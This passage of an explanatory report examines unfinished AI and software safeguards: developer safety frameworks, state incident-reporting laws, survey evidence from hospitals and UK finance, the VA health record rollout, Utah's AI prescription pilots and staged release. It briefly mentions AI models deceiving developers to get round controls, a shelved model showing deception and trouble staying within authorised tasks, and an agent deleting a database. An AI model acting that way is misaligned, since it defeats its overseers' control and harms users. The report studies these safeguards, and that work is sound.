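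Individual marks are debatable. The researchers marked xAI's bug bounties as vague, although their summary of its policy mentions them. They gave Magic, a smaller developer, a clear mark for bounties based on a programme that their summary describes only as a web form for reporting vulnerabilities. Changing a few marks would not alter the general pattern. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that public documents do not reflect everything companies do internally.

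Sidhu and colleagues cite a study by Yan and colleagues of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of them. The monitors caught at most about 62% of the incidents that anyone noticed, and their share of all incidents must be lower if some went unnoticed. Even a company with excellent monitoring software needs a way for people to report incidents, such as a telephone line or inbox, but five of the 11 frameworks mention no reporting channel.

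Other industries also collect reports of near misses, in which something went wrong but luck or a later check prevented harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Such reports would be especially useful for finding unfinished safeguards. For example, an agent that deletes a test database because nothing enforced its instructions reveals the same fault as one that deletes a live database, but does almost no harm.

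### What California and New York require

Two state laws make part of this voluntary disclosure mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security, but may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish their frameworks when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

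Both laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, which is different from publishing them. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will allow 72 hours. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, New York's final text adopts California's definition. That definition covers deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

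That last item is unusual because it can apply before anyone has come to harm. But a broken safeguard is not an incident in itself. If a developer discovers that a monitor has been off for a month and finds no sign that a model misbehaved in that time, the definition does not require a report. The state would get no sign of the failure, just as HMCTS got no sign that court notifications were missing.

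OpenAI has divided its commitments between two documents. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework applies "relevant parts" of the older Preparedness Framework, which also includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

Even an accurate document does not show that a safeguard works. A developer could truthfully report that a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests in tests. But if the filter reads only 80% of the traffic, because one older product bypasses it, it blocks only 76% of dangerous requests overall. The report would omit the unfiltered fifth of the traffic, which an outsider would need to know about. Vague statements are even safer for the developer, because a claim of "appropriate monitoring" cannot be proved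 false.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues describe a similar weakness in financial disclosure in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. US companies that mention AI risks in filings for investors tend to describe them without technical detail, and some overstate how sophisticated their AI is. They warn that companies may comply only superficially with reporting duties that ignore their incentives. They recommend requiring reports only for a narrow set of severe events at first and keeping other reports voluntary.

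Publishing commitments is still useful because it lets outsiders see when a company drops them. Mowshowitz could compare Anthropic's old and new promises and see which had been dropped because Anthropic had published both versions and keeps a dated list of changes.

### Undisclosed, unbuilt or ineffective

A developer that publishes nothing about monitoring its agent may have a good monitor it hasn't disclosed, a monitor that barely works, or no monitor at all. Testing each possibility would require different evidence.

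| State of the monitor | What is true | How an inspector could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed | It runs, but the public record does not mention it | Ask for last week's alerts and what staff did about them |
| Unbuilt | It does not exist, whatever the policy promises | The maker cannot produce any alerts or a running system |
| Ineffective | It runs but misses most of what it should catch | Plant harmless copies of dangerous actions and count the alerts |

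The remedies differ as well. A disclosure law helps most with an undisclosed monitor. It may embarrass a company into building a missing one, but it does little about an ineffective one, because the company may not know that it doesn't work. A partly built safeguard can fit more than one of these descriptions. Railway's delay on deletions, for example, worked on its website but had not been built for requests from programs.

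A headline such as "25 of 30 agents disclose no safety results" does not show how many of the 25 were tested privately and how many were not tested at all. If developers had privately tested 15 of them, a rule requiring publication would immediately give customers safety results for those 15. If developers had tested none, the rule would at first lead to hurried testing or to carefully worded statements in place of results.

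### Hospitals that test their predictive models

A survey can reach organisations that publish nothing. US hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate. These models need local testing because a model built on one hospital's patients and record-keeping habits may do worse elsewhere.

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey on information technology. About 65% used AI or predictive models. Of those, 61% (about 40% of all hospitals) had evaluated them for accuracy with data from their own health system, and 44% (about 29% of all hospitals) had evaluated them for bias.

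Of the hospitals that used models, 79% had models from the company that supplied their electronic health record, and these hospitals may assume that the supplier's own tests are enough. Hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to test. Poorer, independent hospitals may lack the analysts to do it. An instruction to test locally would be a partly built safeguard for them unless someone also paid for the staff.

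These figures are probably too high. A manager filling in a questionnaire may count a supplier's demonstration as a local evaluation, or tick yes because the hospital is supposed to have done one. If a quarter of the hospitals that had done no local test of accuracy still answered yes, the true share would be 48% instead of 61%. Managers may also wrongly answer no because they have not heard of a test that a colleague ran, but they have less incentive to make that mistake.

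### Banks and insurers that rely on suppliers

British regulators have asked financial firms more directly about dependence on suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey in a series that the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions on AI agents.

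Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) announced that the survey was voluntary and open until 31 July. Because the invitation was open, the survey has no meaningful response rate, as nobody knows how many firms considered it and declined. In the 2022 edition, reported in the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), 71 of 168 firms answered (42%). Of those, 72% were using or developing machine learning. The share across all 168 firms would have been 30% if none of the firms that did not answer were doing so, and 88% if all of them were. A similar range cannot be calculated for the 2026 survey.

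Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% claimed it for third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. Because 24% and 81% add up to 105%, at least 5% of respondents must have relied on vendors while also claiming deep knowledge of the systems.

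A contract can give a bank compensation after a failure, but it does not show the bank's staff which loan applications the model handles badly. A vendor's assurance is only as good as its testing. Gailmard and colleagues mention research on legal AI tools that invented material at high rates despite being advertised by their makers as "hallucination-free". A law firm that relied on that assurance and cut back its own checking would be in the position the reliance model describes.

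Firms depend more on third parties for the AI systems where mistakes matter most. Third parties supplied 39% of all reported systems, but 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Only about 7% of systems had that rating. These percentages are shares of systems, and the ten firms reporting the most systems accounted for 43% of the total, so a few large banks could change them a great deal. The 24% and 81% figures, by contrast, count each respondent once.

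Two other figures come close to measuring unfinished safeguards, in which firms have written rules but lack the checks those rules depend on. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 94% had a firm-wide AI policy, set of principles or standard, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic reviews of their systems. At least about 44% therefore had a policy but did not report ongoing monitoring. Some of those policies may never have called for monitoring, and some firms may do it under another name.

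The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) drew on answers from 118 firms. The firms were answering their own regulators, which gave them a reason to look responsible, so the finding that 94% had a policy is less informative than the finding that 24% had deep knowledge of their suppliers' systems. Firms that volunteer for an AI survey are probably more interested in AI than the rest, so monitoring may be rarer in the industry as a whole. The regulators presented the results as evidence about participating firms and warned against direct comparison with earlier years. An apparent trend may partly reflect which firms answered.

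Although 80% of the full-survey respondents had deployed AI agents, only 2%, or about two firms, had given any agent broad autonomy. Another 22%, or about 23 firms, used agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. That protection depends on how well the approver can judge the request, which the survey figures do not measure. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) partly makes up for the limits of self-reporting by giving examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and its testing schemes. Supervisors can see things a firm would leave off a form, but selected examples cannot show how common a fault is.

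Many firms also share the same few suppliers. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, warned that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". That would be a common-mode failure on a national scale. The Treasury has designated four companies, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as critical third parties, and regulators were due to begin overseeing them in July 2026. That oversight covers resilience, such as whether a cloud service stays up, but each bank is still responsible for checking whether a supplier's model treats its customers properly. In the survey, 54% of respondents said they had difficulty applying their model-risk rules to vendors' models.

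### Who answers for a mistake

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of British MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The parliamentary inquiry drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence. The committee lists the limits of human oversight and the lack of effective remedy among the problems with existing protections for people affected by AI.

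The committee found that people often do not know when AI is being used in a way that affects them, and that the systems are too opaque to show why they produced a result. Many regulators deal with some part of AI, but none co-ordinates the others, so some people who are harmed will get no redress. The committee also objected that powerful developers can pass legal liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, although these organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. It called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

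This evidence comes from witnesses, many of whom were arguing for a cause or defending a product, and it does not measure how often remedies fail. But the point about liability fits the financial survey well. British rules hold a bank responsible for its own checks on a supplier, yet three-quarters of the surveyed firms did not claim to know their suppliers' systems deeply. Rosa's county office would be in much the same position if it had to explain at an appeal why its assistant had misread a payslip.

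The right to a remedy, like any other safeguard, may cover only some of the people it is meant to protect. If 100 people receive a wrong decision, 40 of them learn that software was involved, and half of those find the body that can help, the remedy reaches only 20 people, however fairly that body treats them.

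## Evidence on readiness checks and staged release

Even a fair appeals body can correct only the decisions that reach it, so a lot depends on what an organisation does before launch and in the first months afterwards. It can set a pass mark, release the system in stages, test a fallback, compare the number of items received with the number sent, and decide in advance when to stop. Evidence about what these measures achieve is limited.

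### How the remedies work

A release condition needs a numerical threshold and a test large enough to tell whether the system meets it. Suppose Rosa's county will switch on its video link only if 99% of test results reach the benefits file. A test of 30 calls would allow no losses, but a link that loses 3% of results would still pass 40% of the time. A test of 300 calls would allow up to three losses, and the same link would pass only about 2% of the time, while one that loses 0.5% would pass 93% of the time. Common Platform's managers had set conditions with no figures, so no test result could clearly show that the system had failed to meet them. The county should also decide before the test who may waive the condition, because the pressure to launch will be strongest just after a failed test.

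Staged release limits how many people a fault can reach while someone looks for it. If a fault harms 1% of claimants, launching in one office with 500 claimants harms about five people, while launching across a state with 100,000 harms about 1,000. But if nobody looks for faults between stages, the fault will still harm about 1,000 people once the system reaches the whole state.

The county could test its fallback by switching off the video link for an ordinary week. If 200 claimants a week need an identity check and the link normally fails for 15% of them, the counter has to handle 30 extra appointments in a normal week and 200 in a week when the link is down. A trial with three volunteers would not reveal a staff shortage. The best evidence for fallbacks comes from the smartcards in Andhra Pradesh, but the lottery there did not test the fallback separately.

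A stopping rule determines what happens when a safeguard is unavailable, and its effect depends on what it stops. In Jharkhand, a household that could not pass the fingerprint check could not collect its grain. When YouTube was short of reviewers, it mostly stopped the penalty, giving no strikes for videos that no person had seen. Rosa's office could similarly hold back its closing letters whenever the video link is down and keep processing claims, but it would then sometimes pay a person it had not identified. When a coding agent tries to delete a database, stopping the action itself is usually better, because a delay does less damage than a deletion.

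### Counting decisions and letters

Reconciliation compares what one part of a system sent with what the next part received. For example, Rosa's caseworkers might complete 1,200 decisions in a week and the mailing firm might post 1,200 letters.

| | Caseworkers decided | Mailing firm posted |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 800 | 780 |
| Refusals | 400 | 420 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The totals match, so a manager who checked only those would find nothing wrong. The separate counts show that at least 20 people a caseworker approved did not get an approval letter. If the office then matches the lists by case number, it might find that 26 approved claimants received refusals and six refused claimants received approvals. In that case 32 people got the wrong letter, but the counts differ by only 20 because the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

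Even if these lists match perfectly, some people may be on neither. If 1,250 claims were due for a decision that week, 50 people have had no decision and no letter. The office therefore has to start its count with the applications.

Simple counts could have exposed some failures in the earlier cases much sooner. The English and Welsh courts lost an average of almost seven important notifications a day for 15 months without noticing. A daily comparison with the receiving agencies' records would probably have revealed the problem within days, although nobody tested this.

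In Jharkhand, reconciling grain deliveries with recorded sales seems to have reduced fraud, but it also cut households' rations. An office that reconciles its records also needs a rule for who bears the loss when the records don't match.

### The veterans' health record

VA has rolled out its new health record in stages and paused when problems arose. It launched the system in Spokane in October 2020, paused in 2021 to fix early problems, and added four more sites between March and June 2022. In April 2023 it halted further launches because veterans and clinicians were still reporting that the system did not meet expectations. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, VA made one exception during the halt, for a centre in North Chicago that it runs jointly with the Department of Defense.

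The halt came two and a half years after doctors' orders began disappearing into Spokane's unknown queue, but it kept the system out of most of VA's roughly 170 sites. It also shows that an organisation can stop a rollout even after committing billions to it. VA's total reached about $13.84 billion by early 2025.

A pause also has risks. VA's wrong drug codes reached hospitals on the old record system through a database that both systems shared. Connections like this are needed only while some hospitals have switched and others have not, so a pause makes patients depend on them for longer.

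VA resumed deploying its Oracle EHR in April 2026 at four medical centres in Michigan. Four centres in Ohio and Kentucky followed in June (Olsen, 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 4 medical centers in Ohio, Kentucky*), and three in Indiana in August (Hughes, 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 3 medical centers in Indiana*). Anchorage and Cleveland were the last of the year's 13. VA launched the system at all 13 within six months, after taking almost three and a half years to launch it at the first six. It plans 26 more launches in 2027.

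GAO had made 18 recommendations about the programme, and VA restarted it with most of them unfinished. In December 2025, VA had not fully implemented 16 of them. That number fell to 14 in August 2026, according to GAO, and to 11 in November.

Some of these gaps matter more to patients than others. VA still owes Congress a detailed cost estimate and schedule, but a poor schedule can waste money without harming anyone. Ten of the recommendations, all from May 2023, concern users' satisfaction, how requests to fix faults are handled, and independent testing of the system in use. As of August 2026, VA had partly implemented four of the ten and fully implemented none. Since users' complaints had caused the halt, these ten were the closest thing to release conditions for ending it, but GAO can only recommend changes and cannot block a launch.

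The early results from Michigan are fairly good, by VA's account. Officials told GAO that the four centres were generally meeting their performance targets, and concluded that the centres could generally serve veterans as well as before. VA had not finished its survey of user satisfaction. How much the results show also depends on the targets. For example, a hospital that books many thousands of appointments could meet a target based on total appointments even if it lost a few hundred orders.

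A former employee of Oracle, the software's supplier, alleges that the company laid her off for warning supervisors that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could put veterans at risk (Oliverio, 2026, *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*). One person's allegation cannot establish how many patients were at risk. VA could help people assess her claim by publishing the clinical problems still open at each site on its launch day.

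The gaps between launches were short, with about two months between Michigan and the second group of sites. That is enough time to find a screen that freezes, but too little to see many of the effects of missed care. For example, one diabetes patient in Spokane waited 14 months for treatment after the software lost an order. VA would therefore do better to count undelivered orders every day than to wait for signs of harm.

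### AI prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah has more explicit stages. Since October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne creams and other topical treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages with progressively less supervision. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, a physician reviews a sample every week. The second stage may cover either 400 or 500 patients, because Becker's Hospital Review says it ends at the 500th patient, while ASCO says it covers 500.

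A review of a limited number of prescriptions can reliably detect only fairly common errors. If a share p of prescriptions is wrong, the chance that at least one wrong prescription appears among n reviewed is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance at 95% gives the lowest error rate that a stage is likely to reveal. The table assumes one prescription per patient, 400 patients in the second stage and an invented weekly sample of 20.

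| What the physician reviews | Number | Lowest error rate likely to show up | If the physician spots only half of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it goes out | 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Every prescription, afterwards | 400 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| One weekly sample | 20 | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Ten weekly samples | 200 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

Supervision is therefore weakest when the system is treating the most people. If the system issues 200 prescriptions a week and gets 1% of them wrong, a weekly sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including an error. It would take five or six weeks on average to find the first one, and by then about 11 patients would have received a wrong prescription. A mistake that affects one patient in 5,000 would probably go unnoticed in the first two stages. This may be acceptable for acne creams, but the same plan would be much riskier for heart drugs.

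Finding an error also helps only if it changes what happens next. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* rightly asks applicants for benchmarks that their pilot must meet before each new phase, and for a plan to move back a phase if results get worse. A pilot judged only by patient numbers would advance after 100 patients whether the physician had corrected one prescription or 20.

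Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. Not all of the disagreements are errors, since two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams. If a physician disagreed with four of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run disagreement rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 10%.

Utah's earlier pilot has produced more data. The AI service Doctronic has handled renewals of about 190 medicines since January 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that the company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. By the measure in the table above, the first review would probably detect an error rate as low as 1.2%, and the second a rate as low as 0.3%.

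People made 2,317 renewal requests to Doctronic's AI between January and September, and it completed fewer than 600. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But physicians who reviewed renewals found 13 that raised safety concerns and where both reviewers disagreed with the AI. Those 13 are more than 2% of the total if they came from the renewals the AI completed, and about 0.6% if they came from all the requests. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's figures for the state.

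Larger reviews would not help if the reviewers lack the same information that the AI lacks. According to an article by Jaiswal and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, cited by Nonalgorithmic, public materials do not show that Doctronic can see laboratory results. Some of the medicines it renews, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests to be safe. A physician who approves renewals from patients' answers alone could miss the same problem as the software in all 250 cases.

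Utah's doctors objected to how the state had introduced the pilot. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that 11members of the state medical licensing board called for a halt, and that the board's head said he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that it looked forward to involving the board more. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. A practitioner still had to authorise every request at that point, so this is little evidence of how the AI would perform alone. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most measurements of them for later phases.

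The state seems to have learned from the first pilot. Nolla worked with the medical board before launching. Jaiswal and colleagues had criticised Doctronic's terms of service for capping damages, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms.

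Utah is also considering a stricter definition of review. Under a draft law from 24 November, a "meaningful review" would require a licensed clinician to evaluate the specific output before it reaches the patient and to have the authority to reject it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists what would not count, including checking a sample, checking afterwards, and review by a clinician with too little time or information. Only Nolla's first stage could meet this definition. The later stages could continue under a special agreement with the state, but they would not count as meaningful review. The proposal has no bill number yet, so only its design is known.

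### A shelved model and a postponed law

In September 2026, a check changed OpenAI's decision to release a model. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

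Customers had only a short delay, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The public never used the shelved model, so no one knows how much harm the decision prevented. One failed model also does not show how often the tests miss a dangerous one. OpenAI could estimate that rate by training models with deliberate faults and counting how many its tests miss.

The European Union, by contrast, delayed the safeguards and let the systems keep running. The AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. They include human oversight and automatic logging, and they cover software that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. But the technical standards that explain how to comply were unfinished. The amended law applies these duties from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product such as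 a lift or a medical device.

There was a reasonable case for postponing, because companies that had to comply without standards might have produced documents that looked complete but protected nobody. But in the meantime, if an office kept no log of what its assistant did, someone in Rosa's position in Europe would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection. Legislators could have started with simple duties such as logging and postponed those that depended more on detailed standards.

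The European Commission had originally proposed tying the start of the duties to the standards. The duties would have applied a set time after the Commission confirmed that adequate support for compliance was available, with final dates in case that never happened. This was close to a release condition with a deadline. The fixed dates make planning easier for companies, but the duties will apply on those dates even if the standards are not ready. It is too early to know whether the extra time will lead to better safeguards.

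### The case against waiting

Andhra Pradesh's smartcard rollout is a good argument for launching before everything is finished. If the state had waited until everyone had a smartcard, workers would have lost at least two years of the higher earnings the new system brought. The state could launch early with little apparent harm to people without cards because it had a fallback for them.

If Utah waits, some patients may also be worse off, because online renewal matters to people who have no car or cannot take time off work. But the state does not yet know how many such people the pilots have helped, so the benefits are as hard to measure as the harms.

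A staged release also delays the benefits of software that works. Suppose new software would prevent six cases of harm a month across all offices if it works, but cause five extra cases a month if it has a hidden fault. Managers can launch it everywhere or try it in 10% of offices for two months. If the software works, about 11 people come to harm during the trial whom a full launch would have protected. If it has a fault that a full launch would take a year to reveal, the full launch harms 60 people, while a careful trial that finds the fault in two months harms one.

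With these numbers, the trial is worthwhile if the chance of a hidden fault is more than about 15%. If staff would notice the fault within two months anyway, a full launch would harm only ten people, and the chance would have to be more than about 55% to justify the trial. Staging is therefore most valuable for faults that would otherwise go unnoticed, provided that the trial includes some way of finding them. A trial that doesn't look for them has the same drawbacks and prevents almost no harm.

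People who favour early launches also argue, often rightly, that some faults appear only in use. It is hard to imagine a laboratory test predicting that nurses would stick patients' barcodes to doorjambs, and Spokane's staff learned to use the unknown queue well only by working with it. But watching five wards could reveal the doorjamb problem as well as watching 500. Finding rare errors takes thousands of cases, more than a small first stage can provide, so an organisation that wants to catch them has to keep checking after the last stage.

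The older system may also be doing harm while its replacement is delayed. VA's old record system is more than 30 years old, costs a lot to maintain and does not exchange information well with other organisations. Paper ordering in hospitals also seems to have led to drug injuries. Managers therefore have good reason to measure how well the old system works before replacing it. VA's claim that Michigan's hospitals serve veterans as well as before depends on such a measurement. Without one, managers cannot show that the delay is causing deaths or that the new system is an improvement.

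Managers can also often launch the useful part of a system without the part that needs the missing safeguard. Rosa's office could let its assistant read payslips and draft approvals now, and hold every refusal until a caseworker has opened the payslip. Some refusals would be late, so the office would need to track how many were waiting and for how long.
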